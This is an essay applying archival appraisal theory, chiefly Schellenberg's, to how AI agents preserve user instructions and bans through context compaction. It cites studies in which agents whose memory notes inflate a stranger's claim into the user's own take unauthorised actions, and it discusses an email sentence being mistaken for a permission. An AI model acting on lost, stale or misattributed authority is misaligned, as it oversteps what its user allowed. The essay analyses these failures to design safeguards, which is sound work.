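The US Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationed goods during the Second World War, kept less than 1% of its records. For each of its four programmes (price control, rationing, accounting and enforcement), its Records Branch selected certain kinds of records from the national, regional, district and local offices to cover every aspect of how the agency directed and carried out the programme. It kept only a limited number of enforcement case files, some because they illustrated a type of sanction and others because they raised an interesting point of law or marked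 a major event in the agency's litigation. The agency also named a few local rationing boards as "record boards" and kept all their papers, which Schellenberg thought was probably more than anyone needed.

The 1% figure is an example, not a quota. An agency that repeatedly handles the same few kinds of case can presumably reduce its records further than most agencies can.

### From a government office to an agent

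Taking Schellenberg's argument over to an AI agent requires several further premises:

1. After a compaction, the agent is in much the same position as the successor in the British pamphlet. Whoever did the work up to now is gone, and the work has to continue from the papers.
2. Some of those papers concern authority. They show who authorised the agent, what it may do, what somebody has forbidden and what somebody has since revoked. They do for the agent what evidential records do for an agency.
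3. Other papers concern the task, such as the number of emails in a mailbox, the contents of a file or the error message from the last test. They play the informational part.
4. Entries about authority deserve a place even if nobody can foresee when the agent will need them.
5. They are short and seldom recoverable, whereas facts about the task are bulky and often recoverable.

If these premises hold, entries about authority should have priority when space is limited, and facts should get whatever space is left. In Yue's session, one line would have covered authority: the agent works for Yue, may suggest deletions, and may not carry them out until Yue agrees. The email listings would all have counted as facts.

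The analogy between an agent after compaction and an official's successor is fairly safe, although the agent also has its most recent messages and the successor can usually ask colleagues. The other premises need more support.

#### A rule in force is not yet an archival record

Schellenberg defines evidential value as a secondary value, belonging to records that the office no longer needs for its own business. A constraint still in force has primary value, so an archivist would not yet consider its secondary value. The agent should remember "wait for my approval" because the job isn't finished, regardless of whether the instruction might later serve as evidence of how Yue ran an inbox.

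Primary value alone can't determine the order of priority, because the email listings also have it while the agent is sorting the mail. But Schellenberg noticed that primary value lasts much longer for some records than for others. The papers on a routine transaction usually go out of use when an official closes the case. A policy often stays in effect long after the transaction that prompted it, so it is hard to tell when the office will no longer need the record. Similarly, an agent is done with a batch of listings once it has sorted them, but Yue's instruction applies to every later batch as well. The evidential label therefore picks out the right entries, though an entry's priority for a working agent depends on how long it stays in use.

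#### Archives are mostly full of information

In *Informational Values* (1956), Schellenberg wrote that most modern public records in archives are kept for their information about particular people, events and conditions. His examples from the US National Archives include census schedules, military service records, pension files and passenger lists. These records also reveal something about the agencies that made them, but so little for their bulk that it hardly influenced the decision to keep them.

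However, giving one kind of record a large share of the space does not mean giving it priority. Evidence is compact, and Schellenberg presumed that other records would show more effectively what these agencies had done. An agent with a memory limit of 4,000 tokens could use 500 for authority and 3,500 for facts and still give priority to authority.

Schellenberg called evidence of organisation and functioning the minimum and thought that values beyond it were "more debatable", but he didn't say that evidence should always be kept over information when there is room for only one. For an agent, the case for always putting evidence first depends heavily on facts being recoverable, and some aren't. If a customer gives a delivery address in a chat and the agent hasn't recorded it anywhere else, that address is as hard to recover as any rule. Archivists also consider whether information exists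 elsewhere when they test whether it is unique.

#### Some facts decide what a rule means

Suppose there are two databases, "orders-a" and "orders-b", and a user tells an agent never to change the live one. Ten messages later, the user mentions that the live one is "orders-b". The ban limits what the agent is authorized to do, while the name of the live database is a fact about the task. If the agent keeps the ban but loses the fact, it may change "orders-b" without realizing that it is breaking the ban.

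This is the overlap that Schellenberg found in diplomacy and war, and it calls for an exception. A fact should be kept with a rule if a different fact would make the rule forbid different actions. This test covers which database is live but not how many rows it has. Without some such limit, the exception would erase the distinction, since nearly any fact can be connected to some rule.

A fact kept this way can also go out of date. If the company later switches its live service to "orders-a", the agent will protect the wrong database. It is probably better to store both the way to identify the live database ("the one named in the website's settings file") and its name when the agent last checked.

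A user may also state a constraint as a plain fact. Someone who tells an agent ordering lunch that "Sam is allergic to nuts" expects it to order nothing with nuts in it. If the agent sorted statements by wording, it would file this one with the facts and might discard it to make room for a less important fact, such as the price of sandwiches. The statement belongs with the constraints because it limits what the agent may order.

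#### Keeping a rule for which nobody foresees a use

Only some of Schellenberg's reasons for keeping evidence justify using a working agent's memory budget. To stay consistent and avoid repeating past mistakes, the agent needs the entry in its context. Proof of faithful stewardship is for someone else, such as the user or an auditor, and a log file outside the context serves that purpose just as well.

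Rules that seem irrelevant at the time are still worth keeping. Suppose an agent under an instruction never to issue a refund spends three days on code that has nothing to do with payments. A summariser that judges relevance by the recent work would likely leave the instruction out, and the agent would no longer have it when a customer asks for a refund on the fourth day. Like an agency's basic records, the rule should be kept even if nobody can predict when it will matter.

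#### Recognising the entries in time

All this assumes that somebody can tell the entries about authority from the rest. Schellenberg knew that this is hard in an office, where officials can't always recognise a policy document when they create it, because a policy usually arises from a particular transaction and the document is then filed among papers of no lasting interest. He also noted the "curious anomaly" that the more important a matter is, the less likely an archivist is to find complete documentation of it. Officials often settle important matters in a meeting or by telephone, whereas routine business leaves full and orderly records.

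A rule may begin as a remark about a single case. If an agent proposes to archive a message and the user answers "not that one, it's from a client", the user may mean only that email or every email from a client. The agent can ask which at the time, but after compaction it may no longer know that the answer was unclear.

### The case against selecting by content

Some archivists would object to this procedure because it selects records by their content. Menne-Haritz (1994), in *Appraisal or Documentation*, argued that archivists should keep whatever makes an organisation's decision-making visible, rather than pick out documents on subjects that somebody considers important.

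In the early 1980s, East Germany's archival administration listed about 500 events that archives ought to document, including the growth of reading as a lifelong habit. Historians at the Humboldt University approved the list, and the Ministry of the Interior gave it official force. Archivists then had to find files that illustrated a view of history the state had already accepted. Menne-Haritz objects that such a plan requires the results of historical research before archivists have prepared the sources for it. This objection also applies outside dictatorships.

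On this view, evidence lies mostly in the marks on documents and their arrangement, rather than in their wording. A cross or a line on a paper may show that the responsible official saw it, and the order of papers in a file may show how the work proceeded. Menne-Haritz thinks many readers of Schellenberg mistakenly look for evidence in manuals and guidelines, partly because of his phrasing. A manual describes a process, so it provides more information, but only the traces the process left show the process itself. Without those traces, the information in a file can mislead, because officials always wrote it down for some purpose.

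Both points apply to agents to some extent. A summariser's prompt with fixed headings resembles a small documentation plan, since its writer had to guess what would matter in future sessions. The force of an instruction also depends on traces that its wording doesn't contain. Suppose one of the emails in Yue's inbox had included the sentence "Delete everything older than a month." Those words would have been a permission if Yue had written them, but only text in an email if a stranger had. If a summary keeps the sentence without its author, the agent can't tell whether it may act on it.

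Schellenberg reported a wartime experiment that failed for a related reason. One agency planned to take policy documents, in the broadest sense, out of their files and arrange them in a separate collection by the Dewey decimal system. Nobody could define the criteria well enough, and he thought that documents lose much of their meaning in any case when they are removed from the files of the office that made them. A pinned list of constraints similarly separates the user's instructions from the conversation around them. An easy remedy is to record in each entry who gave the instruction, when, and what it was a reply to. Since Wang and colleagues' extractor takes constraints only from the user's messages, an instruction in a stranger's email should not get onto its list.

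But Menne-Haritz plays down the text of rules, and this part of the argument fits agents less well. An instruction that everyone ignored gives a historian poor evidence of how an office worked, but it still binds an agent. An agent that learned its duties only from traces of past practice would treat each of its own violations as a sign that the rule no longer applied. It needs the wording of the rule as well as the traces, which show whose rule it is and whether it is still in force.

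Archivists have also defended content for its own sake. *Schellenberg in Cyberspace* (Henry, 1998) responds to David Bearman and others, who took a stricter position than Menne-Haritz and wanted to count electronic documents as records only if they were evidence of business transactions. Henry objected that this would exclude most databases and personal papers. It would also be a poor way to choose what to keep. In 1996 the US patent office submitted 54 electronic systems to the National Archives for appraisal. Granting patents is an important function, so an archivist who considered only the function could have kept all 54. Henry, who did the appraisal, considered the content and found one worth keeping permanently.

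Greene, in *The Surest Proof*, goes further and treats researchers' use of records as the main test of their value. When the FBI and the National Archives decided which case files to preserve, they applied criteria close to the evidential ones, and many files didn't meet them. Users cared at least as much about the information in the files, and successfully demanded that the archives save more of them. Greene also counted requests at the Minnesota Historical Society and found that minute books, a classic record of how a body made its decisions, accounted for less than 1% of requests for business records.

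Frequency of use would be a dangerous test for an agent's constraints, though, because a ban on refunds may go unused for weeks and then matter once. Greene allows for something like this by making an exception for a narrow range of vital records, which archives must keep even if nobody consults them. One suggested example is an institution's minute books, when they are the primary legal record of its decisions. A user's instructions have a similar standing for an agent. Frequency of use is a much better test for facts, because a fact the agent keeps looking up is probably worth keeping.

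Menne-Haritz accepts that judging content can supplement appraisal but never replace it. German practice is divided. According to *The German appraisal discussion since 1990* (Taylor, 2016), the federal archives and the state archives of Baden-Württemberg start from the tasks of the administration, while municipal and university archives typically use documentation plans. The archivist Robert Kretzschmar proposed a compromise in which archivists use a catalogue of topics to prepare an appraisal and check the result for gaps, without being bound by it when they decide what to keep.

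For an agent, too, a list of topics seems most useful as a check for gaps. The harness would first keep the user's instructions, each with its author and date. It could then compare them against headings such as money, deletion and contact with outsiders. If the agent is about to work in an area for which it has no instructions, that would be a good moment to ask.

### Four hard cases

#### A revoked rule

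A user forbids an agent to touch the invoices folder on Monday and lifts the ban on Wednesday. Schellenberg would have kept both messages. He wanted complete sets of an agency's directives, including superseded ones, and he observed that records of an old policy help explain the change to a new one.

The agent can usually do without the history, but it may well need the revocation. If Monday's ban survives in a notes file or an old summary and Wednesday's message lifting it doesn't, the agent will think the ban still applies. That is a nuisance, but losing the withdrawal of a permission is worse, as in Chu's example of the renamed folder. A revocation should therefore last at least as long as the agent can reach any copy of what it revoked, especially if it withdrew a permission. One line with the current position and its source is normally enough, such as "Invoices folder: editing allowed,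 user's message of Wednesday". The wording of the old ban can go into a file.

#### The reason behind a rule

Schellenberg attached great importance to reasons, so he wanted archivists to look carefully even at the background papers of research offices, which often explain why a programme began and why officials ran it as they did.

Knowing the reason for a rule helps an agent most where the rule's wording doesn't cover every case. An agent can obey "don't email the supplier before Friday" without knowing why. But if it knows that the user is still negotiating the price, it can work out that it shouldn't place an order through the supplier's website either.

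Keeping the reason also brings a risk. If the agent reads on Wednesday that the two sides have agreed on a price, it may conclude that the ban has lapsed, although the user said Friday and may have had other reasons. A short reason is worth keeping when the scope of a rule is unclear, as long as the agent uses it only to understand the rule and lets the user decide when to lift it. If there is room for only one, the agent must keep the rule.

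#### A one-day exclusion

The instruction "Leave the shared calendar alone today, the auditors are using it" will be of no use as an instruction tomorrow. Schellenberg distinguished lasting regulations from notices that are usually temporary, but he wanted archives to have a set of everything an agency issued, because even a temporary order is evidence of how the agency worked.

Until it expires at midnight, the rule deserves the same protection as a permanent ban, but it deserves none afterward. An entry that repeats the rule word for word will still contain the word "today" the next morning, and the agent may keep avoiding the calendar for as long as the entry survives. The entry therefore needs a date, and also a time zone if the user is in another country. If somebody later asks why the agent postponed a meeting, they can find the answer in a log outside the context.

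#### A log of past approvals

Suppose the agent asks permission to delete 200 emails, one at a time, and the user approves 188. Each answer concerns authority, so the mapping seems to give all 200 answers priority over every fact about the task. At 30 tokens each, they would take up 6,000 tokens, and the premise that such entries are small would no longer be true.

Schellenberg distinguished between directing a policy and executing it. Most of these answers belong to execution, and each has served its purpose once the agent has acted on it. For transactions of this kind, he thought it was usually enough to keep summaries, some particularly significant cases and some representative ones.

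For an agent, the summary can simply be a count and a pointer to the full log. The significant cases include approvals that the agent has not yet acted on, refusals that still apply, and any answer that contains a general rule. A reply such as "yes, and you needn't ask me about newsletters" gives a standing permission among routine replies, which is where Schellenberg expected to find policy.

An agent should depart from Schellenberg's advice on representative cases. A reader in an archive can learn how an office worked from five typical approvals without being tempted to approve anything. An agent that finds five approved deletions in its memory, and no refusals, may conclude that deletion is generally fine. Gamage raised a similar possibility, that a model's earlier messages act as examples for its later ones. Used approvals are therefore safer in the log, where the user can check them,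 than in the part of memory that guides the agent's next step.

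## When a summary can replace the original

Moving used approvals to a log is safe because the agent or the user can still look them up there. When Schellenberg judged whether information belonged in an archive, he similarly began by checking whether it was available elsewhere, and he considered its importance last.

### Uniqueness, form and importance

Schellenberg set three tests for records that archivists value for their information.

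The first test is uniqueness. Information is unique if no other source has it "in as complete and as usable a form", so partial overlap with other sources doesn't disqualify it. An archivist has to know the other sources well to apply this test. The National Archives once considered about 100,000 cubic feet of corporate tax returns. The analyst found similar information elsewhere on many but not all of the companies, and concluded that other sources were better for studying the economy or any important company. Archivists also have to look for duplicates. For example, the regional and national offices of the Office of Price Administration both held some of the same price data filed by firms.

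The second test is form. Schellenberg preferred records that hold many facts in little space, make sense to outsiders, and are arranged so the facts are easy to find. A chemist's notebook may fail this test because only the chemist can follow it. Good form can even justify keeping a duplicate, as when the National Archives kept a second set of reports from agricultural attachés because it was arranged more conveniently than the State Department's set.

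Importance comes last because it belongs to "the realm of the imponderable". Nobody can say for certain whether records are important, for what purpose and to whom. Archivists can establish uniqueness and form from facts, so considering these first lets them settle many cases without guessing what future researchers will want.

### Whether the agent can find it again

For an agent, the test of uniqueness becomes a question of whether an entry is recoverable from a file, a tool or the user.

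Suppose an agent is building a website for one of the user's clients. The specification is a 60-page file on disk, about 30,000 tokens long. The user has also said once, in the chat, "Don't contact the client until I've spoken to their lawyer."

The agent can drop all 60 pages of the specification and keep only the file's location. When it reaches the payment page and doesn't know which cards to accept, it will notice the gap and open the file. But the ten words about the client exist nowhere else, and the agent wouldn't notice they were missing. If it had a question about the logo, it could find the client's address in the specification and send an email. A summariser asked to keep whatever is most important might well favour the specification over those ten words, since nearly everything the agent does comes from it.

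Nobody had to decide whether the specification or the ban mattered more, which is the advantage of Schellenberg's order.

A copy of the original has to stay within the agent's reach. A temporary folder may be empty by tomorrow, and a web page may change. The user is a less dependable source than a file, because people sleep, forget their exact words and get tired of questions. An agent that has forgotten a ban also won't know to ask about it. A general habit of asking the user before messaging any outsider would help, because the answer would remind the agent of the ban.

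The form test matters for agents too. A reply such as "not that one either" may be unrecoverable, but without the surrounding conversation it is as obscure as the chemist's notebook, so it needs a short explanation beside it. Importance still matters, since a remark about the weather is also unrecoverable. By that stage importance is much easier to judge, because the only question is whether the agent would act differently without the entry.

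### What a summary is good enough for

Schellenberg accepted summaries in place of many statistical records. Researchers almost always use business and agricultural census returns in the aggregate, and the published tables gave them satisfactory totals. But he defended keeping the original population schedules from 1790 to 1880, even though the Census Bureau had published so much that a list of its publications filled a sizeable book. He did so because anyone tracing where a nationality group settled may have only people's names as evidence, and family historians need the individual entries.

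He made a similar distinction for scientific data. Tables of results usually give only averages, so essential detail may disappear. An archive can still do without the raw data from most laboratory experiments, because scientists can repeat the experiments. It can't do without old observations of the earth or the oceans, because nobody can make them again.

An agent can rerun its tests, much as a scientist can repeat a laboratory experiment, so "412 tests passed, 3 failed", with the names of the three, is an adequate summary. The agent may be unable to reproduce an error that appeared once on a live server, just as no one can repeat a weather observation, so it should save the full message.

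Rules resemble the population schedules, because an agent always applies a rule to a particular act. "The user set several limits on email" may be an accurate summary, but it is useless to an agent about to send a message. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in consolidation, which condenses an agent's history into lasting notes. Consolidation can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and leave a summary that still scores well on overall recall.

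### Whether an official history can replace the files

After the Second World War, American archivists faced this question with the files of the wartime agencies. W. J. Wilson, a historian at the Office of Price Administration, argued in January 1946 that administrative files were like statistical data and almost useless to historians until somebody summarised them. Wilson would have allowed archivists to destroy such files in any of three cases:

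1. Somebody has extracted the important historical information and presented it satisfactorily as a narrative. Archivists might still keep some samples and a few outstanding documents.
2. The files are so defective or confused that nobody is ever likely to base a history on them.
3. Historians are unlikely to use the files fairly soon.

Wilson admitted that the analogy with statistics was imperfect. Schellenberg replied in 1956 that the conclusion "goes too far", because nobody can write a definitive history of an administration. Official historians may be biased or poor at synthesis, and they write very soon after the events. He wanted archives to keep "the evidence on which reinterpretations can be based", not only the current official interpretation. He also thought agencies' annual reports were inadequate, because they were brief and contained little unfavourable to the agencies.

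Compaction works as if Wilson's first condition were always met. The harness accepts every summary, whether or not it is satisfactory, and usually sets aside no outstanding documents. Much like an official historian, the summariser writes immediately after the events and, when the same model acts as both agent and summariser, about its own work. Applying Wilson's third condition to an agent would be even worse, because it would discard any ban unlikely to come up soon.

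Schellenberg was thinking of later scholars with new questions. An agent also returns to its rules with new questions when it meets a case that nobody considered while writing the summary.

### What paraphrase does to a rule

The instruction "delete nothing until I confirm" has four elements: the act it forbids, its scope (everything the agent might delete), the event that ends it and the one person who can lift it. The summaries in this table are invented but plausible, and each loses at least one of these elements.

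| Summary | What the agent might now do |
|---|---|
| "The user is cautious about deletion." | Delete things, as long as it is careful |
| "Confirm before deleting." | Accept a colleague's approval, or its own second check, as the confirmation |
| "Don't delete emails." | Delete calendar entries, and keep refusing to delete emails after the user has confirmed |
| "Deletions are awaiting confirmation." | Treat the deletions as already planned, and the next "keep going" as the confirmation |

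The original is ambiguous too, because one confirmation might cover a single batch of emails or everything the agent deletes from then on. An agent that has the exact words can notice this and ask which is meant. A paraphrase may keep only one reading, with no sign that there was another. Schellenberg's argument about reinterpretation therefore applies even to this five-word instruction.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents lose constraints when their context is rewritten, rather than when it is shortened. Part of the evidence is that agents solved as many programming problems when the harness replaced old observations with placeholders as when a model summarised them. But that result doesn't show whether the constraints survived. Shortening without rewriting can also lose constraints, as it did when Wang and colleagues kept only the last five turns.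 Placeholders are probably safer simply because they replace tool output and leave the user's messages alone.

Exact wording has a weakness of its own. The word "I" in the instruction means nothing unless the agent also knows who wrote it.

### The War Production Board's policy file

Schellenberg's warning about a wartime file of policy documents therefore applies to a list of exact quotations. He thought the documents had lost much of their meaning outside their original files. He did not name the agency, but the file's name and decimal arrangement match the Policy Documentation File of the War Production Board, which directed American war production. Writing from the Board's successor agency, Stark considered that file a success in *Policy Documentation in the War Production Board* (1946).

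Stark's main argument was that the original files had little order worth preserving. The Board employed over 22,000 people at its height, and at one time its offices occupied 72 buildings in Washington. The Board reorganised constantly, and officials took their files from job to job or left them for the next occupant of the room. Shipbuilding records turned up among those of the radio and radar division.

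The records staff therefore picked out the important documents, filed them by subject, and stamped each one with the number of the collection it came from. They also cut up the minutes of major committees and stapled each excerpt to a sheet that gave its source and date. Because each extract carried a label describing its context, this method in effect addressed Schellenberg's concern ten years before he wrote about it.

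Stark's account also supports some of his criticism. Stark's first answer to how to recognise a policy document is "We just select them." The selection grew broader as the Board's historians asked for less important material, and the staff eventually decided to make this the Board's only permanent file, apart from certain administrative records. They expected it to hold about 1,400 of some 300,000 feet of records, or less than half of one percent. But the stamps pointed to collections that the staff no longer thought worth keeping, so many stamps would eventually refer to records that no longer existed.

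The staff tested their selection by searching the original collection whenever they couldn't find a requested document in the new file. According to Stark, they never found it there either. That is decent evidence that they hadn't overlooked much that people wanted at the time. It doesn't show what a reader loses by seeing a letter without the papers that surrounded it, or what later historians might have asked for.

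The file still exists. The National Archives' *Records of the War Production Board* lists 843 feet of it, plus 290 feet of documents the staff had selected but never filed before the successor agency closed. The archives also hold files from individual offices, so the selection did not become the only lasting record.

An agent's list of constraints has one large advantage over the Board's file because text takes up so little disk space that a harness can keep the whole transcript, and a pointer to message 12 will still work. But a transcript is in far better order than the Board's files were, so a sentence taken out of it can lose more context.

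### Whether a list can carry its own context

Besides its author, date and occasion, each entry can record a rule's exact wording, its scope and a pointer to the source. For the deletion rule, an entry might look like this:

- **Words:** "delete nothing until I confirm"
- **Author:** the mailbox's owner, 3 March, 09:14, answering the agent's offer to clear old mail
- **Scope, as the agent understands it:** everything in this mailbox, until the owner confirms
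- **Source:** transcript, message 12

This entry takes perhaps 70 tokens instead of seven, which is practical for a few dozen rules. The scope is the agent's interpretation, so the entry labels it as one and keeps it separate from the user's words. The pointer to the transcript is for cases where the entry isn't enough. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a different group from the one that tested compaction, explains why the full transcript is still necessary. Two different runs can leave the same record of supporting evidence, so that record alone can't show how an agent ran.

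This answers much of Schellenberg's objection if the extra fields survive and the agent takes notice of them. Research from 2026 gives reasons to doubt both.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied software that turns conversations into notes for later sessions. They built 350 pairs of histories from customer-service conversations. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim directly, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same claim comes from another source, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant. A later task then calls for an action based on the claim, such as updating the user's profile, which is permissible only if the user made the claim.

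The researchers ran seven sets of note-writing instructions, most of them based on existing memory products, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave a claim more authority than its source allowed, which the researchers call authority collapse. For example, a stranger's report became "The user lives in Seattle". The remaining combination avoided this only because its notes left out all 350 unauthorised claims.

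The count of 48 is a poor measure of how often this happened. On average, the notes gave undue authority to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims and omitted 74%. But of the claims they kept, just over two thirds had gained undue authority. When the researchers required the models to keep these claims, the share with inflated authority rose to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when the instructions also required the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement by the user.

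In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave agents ready-made notes to see which details in them changed the agents' behaviour. An authority label is a separate field that classifies a note by what it may be used for.

| Content of the note | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
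| Claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the claim, the agents acted about equally often whether or not they were authorised to. Naming the source in the text helped surprisingly little. Recording only who gave an instruction may therefore not be enough, and an entry should also have a field for what the instruction permits or forbids. Even this is not reliable on every model, since GPT-5.4 mini still took unauthorised actions in 13.4% of cases when it had both the source and the label.

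The researchers supplied correct labels in that experiment. When a model assigned the labels in a complete system, they reduced unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the number of authorised tasks completed barely changed. But labels can't restore claims that the notes omit, and the notes contained only 256 of the 350 authorised claims. The study measured only claims that gained authority, so it doesn't show how often a user's ban becomes mere information.

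Stark mentions, apparently with amusement, an early proposal to label every document at its origin to show whether it had permanent value. That was hopeless in an agency with thousands of typists. A harness can label the source of a message much more easily, because each message already arrives marked as coming from the user, the model or a tool.

Ordinary software can also lose such fields, even when no model makes an error. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. The system draws short lessons from an agent's past runs and merges similar ones into guidelines, each with a count of the lessons behind it. An earlier version rebuilt the details of each merged guideline from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count and a tag that another team relied on.

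The same team found that a short summary could discard most of a memory's value. Their first merging prompt asked for a small set of highly relevant rules and produced twelve. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, those twelve rules raised DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate by 2.9 percentage points, while the full set of 191 guidelines raised it by 9.5. Of the 191 guidelines, 144 were each based on a single lesson.

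These guidelines are advice about how to do a task, not constraints. A weaker model also did better with about 29 selected guidelines than with all 199 of its own. But Jayaram and colleagues think a summariser discards such lessons because each occurred only once. A user may well state a ban only once, so a summariser could discard it for the same reason.

IBM's system now checks that the counts have the same total before and after a merge. If the merge leaves out a lesson, the system copies it over word for word. A harness could protect a list of constraints the same way, by comparing the entries and their fields before and after each compaction and using the older copy to restore anything missing.

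A check like this can't establish whether an entry is right. One guideline in IBM's system, which several runs had produced independently, was to keep loading pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The guideline depended on the page limit but didn't state it. The team had to correct it by hand, instructing the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty.

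## Retention schedules: fixing in advance how long a rule lasts

Even a list copied without error can mislead an agent if a rule on it has since ended. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* includes a small test of this, with five scenarios run on seven models, in which the user revoked or changed a constraint partway through a conversation. Models that had only the conversation followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers put the outdated list of rules back into the context, models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases. With an updated list, none did. A harness that pins rules therefore also needs a reliable way to end them.

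Government offices have a similar problem with paper records, and they mostly settle it in advance. A retention schedule is an approved list of how long an office keeps each class of record and what happens to it afterward. A clerk with an old invoice looks up its class and follows the schedule, without having to judge whether that invoice is worth keeping.

### One item from a US schedule

The General Records Schedules cover the kinds of records most US federal agencies have. Item 010 of the National Archives' *GRS 1.1* (2014) covers records of buying goods and services, paying bills, collecting debts, and accounting.

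| Part | What item 010 has |
|---|---|
| Class | Financial transaction records, in the official copy held by the responsible office |
| Cut-off | Final payment or cancellation |
| Retention period | Six years, or longer if the agency's business requires it |
| Disposition | Temporary, so the agency destroys the records |
| Legal authority | DAA-GRS-2013-0003-0001, approved on 12 June 2014 |

The cut-off is the point at which a record goes out of active use and its retention period begins. If an agency signs a contract in 2018 and makes the last payment in 2021, it may destroy the contract in 2027. Another contract from 2018 with payments still due has not reached its cut-off.

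In the National Archives' *The General Records Schedules* (2024), the item bases its six years on the statute that generally gives people six years to sue the US government. The approval form lists 34 earlier items that item 010 replaced, two of them from 1952. A note exempts accounts concerning American Indians, because the government may need them in litigation over its role as trustee. Item 011 lets offices destroy all other copies once they have no business use for them. The schedule seems settled, since the National Archives' *GRS Status Updates* (2026) listed no pending revision of it in June.

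An entry for a constraint can have the same five parts, but the cut-off has a different effect. An agency may still need a contract for six years after the cut-off, whereas a constraint stops binding the agent at its cut-off and is useful afterwards only as a record. A schedule for constraints therefore has to set both how long the rule stays in the agent's context and how long a log keeps its wording.

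### Rules that end with an event

Some retention periods run from the day a record was created, as in "destroy when 3 years old". Others, like the one in item 010, run from a later event. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About the General Records Schedules (GRS) Machine-Implementable Format* (2023) sorts these events into four types: the end of a financial year, a final action such as closing a case, the end of any need for the record, and the record becoming "superseded or obsolete". A record is superseded when a later one replaces it, and obsolete when it is no longer in effect.

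The General Records Schedules use this last trigger for safe combinations. A combination works until somebody changes it, however old it is, and then it is useless. Most constraints work the same way. "Never email the press" applies in full until the user withdraws it, even if that is a hundred days later.

Software can detect that a rule has been replaced much more easily than it can detect that a rule has become obsolete. When a user replaces a rule, the software can find the new message. A rule can become obsolete without any message, for example when an audit ends and nobody tells the agent that it can use the server again. The National Archives' *Guide to Machine-Implementable Disposition Instructions* (2025) similarly distinguishes dates and steps in an automated process, which a system can act on by itself, from decisions that a record is obsolete or that nobody needs it, which a person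 has to make.

The National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) advises agencies to limit the instruction "destroy when no longer needed". That instruction leaves the decision to individual users, who then destroy some records too early and keep others too long. A prompt that tells a summariser to keep whatever is still relevant has the same weakness.

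Rules that combine conditions can also be ambiguous. The National Archives gives an example that no system can apply: "Destroy when 3 years old or after superseded or obsolete, whichever is appropriate." It could mean three years after creation, three years after replacement, or immediately after replacement. Users often write similar instructions. "Don't publish until Friday or until legal signs off" could expire at the earlier event or the later one. The agent should ask which one the user means while the user is still there, and store the answer with the rule.

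### Records that nobody may destroy yet

US agencies may not destroy a federal record unless an approved schedule covers it, and they must treat unscheduled records as permanent. Compaction has the opposite default, since it may discard anything that no rule protects. An agent can adopt the archival default for constraints, which are short, but not for everything, because email listings alone would soon fill the context window. An instruction that fits no known class would then stay in the context until somebody classified it.

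Agencies sometimes have to keep records past their scheduled date because of a lawsuit, an investigation or an audit. Lawyers call this a legal hold. Under the National Archives guide, an agency needs no approval for a court-ordered extension, but it must report the order within 30 days. If the agency wants to keep the records for more than one additional year, it has to submit a new schedule.

A legal hold preserves the record of a rule without bringing the rule back into force, just as an expired contract stays expired while a court examines it. If someone is investigating why an agent deleted mail, the harness should stop clearing old transcripts, summaries and lists of rules, but it should not put the old lists back into the agent's context, because the agent may well obey them.

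Offices also keep copies of essential or vital records, the ones they would need to restore their functions after an emergency. Under the National Archives schedule, they destroy these copies when the next cycle of copies replaces them. Each compaction is a small emergency of this kind for an agent, and its list of constraints is much like a set of essential records. The rule for full system backups is stricter and probably a better model. An agency may destroy a backup only once it has verified the second backup made afterward and no longer needs the old one to restore the system. A harness could likewise keep the last two lists on disk until it has checked their replacements.

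### What the 2026 guidance on AI covers

On 21 August 2026, William Fischer, the acting chief records officer for the US government, sent federal agencies new guidance on AI. *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (Fischer, 2026) covers only requirements under the Federal Records Act. It governs which materials an agency must keep as records and does not apply to what an AI agent keeps in its context.

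According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether using an AI system creates a federal record depends on what the agency does with the material.

| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agency saves it in its own system, and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes | An employee tries out a question and never uses the result |
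| Output | The agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business | Nobody acts on it |
| Audit trail | The agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation | An employee keeps it only as a reminder, or it merely sits in the AI system |

A log's status can therefore change. An agency might log everything its staff do on an AI platform without creating a record. If its security department then suspects one employee of misuse and captures that person's log for an investigation, the log becomes a record.

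Many AI records will need only short retention. The guidance describes a transitory record as one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy the record when it no longer needs it. An intermediary record is used to make a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists.

These descriptions leave out an important condition in the schedule itself, the National Archives' *GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records Revision* (2023). Neither class includes records that an agency needs to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". Agencies must also keep an intermediary record until they have finished using it, even if the final record already exists. If an agent's first summary contains the only note of an official's approval, it is probably evidence of a decision,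 and the agency could not destroy it under this schedule, though it may look like an intermediary record because the second summary draws on it.

The guidance lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, recording meetings and revising text. None of them involves an agent working for hours on its own. An agency could save every transcript and comply fully, but still have an agent that forgets its instructions in the middle of a job.

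The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* starts from the opposite position and treats all AI content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. The results are fairly similar in practice, because Australian agencies can destroy most prompts once they no longer need them. They may need to keep the prompts behind important records and decisions, and they should keep more supporting records the more they rely on a system to make decisions. On that principle, an agent that acts alone would need a fuller log than an assistant that drafts letters.

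### Why age and use are poor guides

Schellenberg found policy documents hard to schedule because policies outlive the transactions that produced them. He also complained that archivists usually had to separate these documents from trivia late, when they were no longer easy to recognize. This is a reason for an agent to classify a constraint as soon as the user states it.

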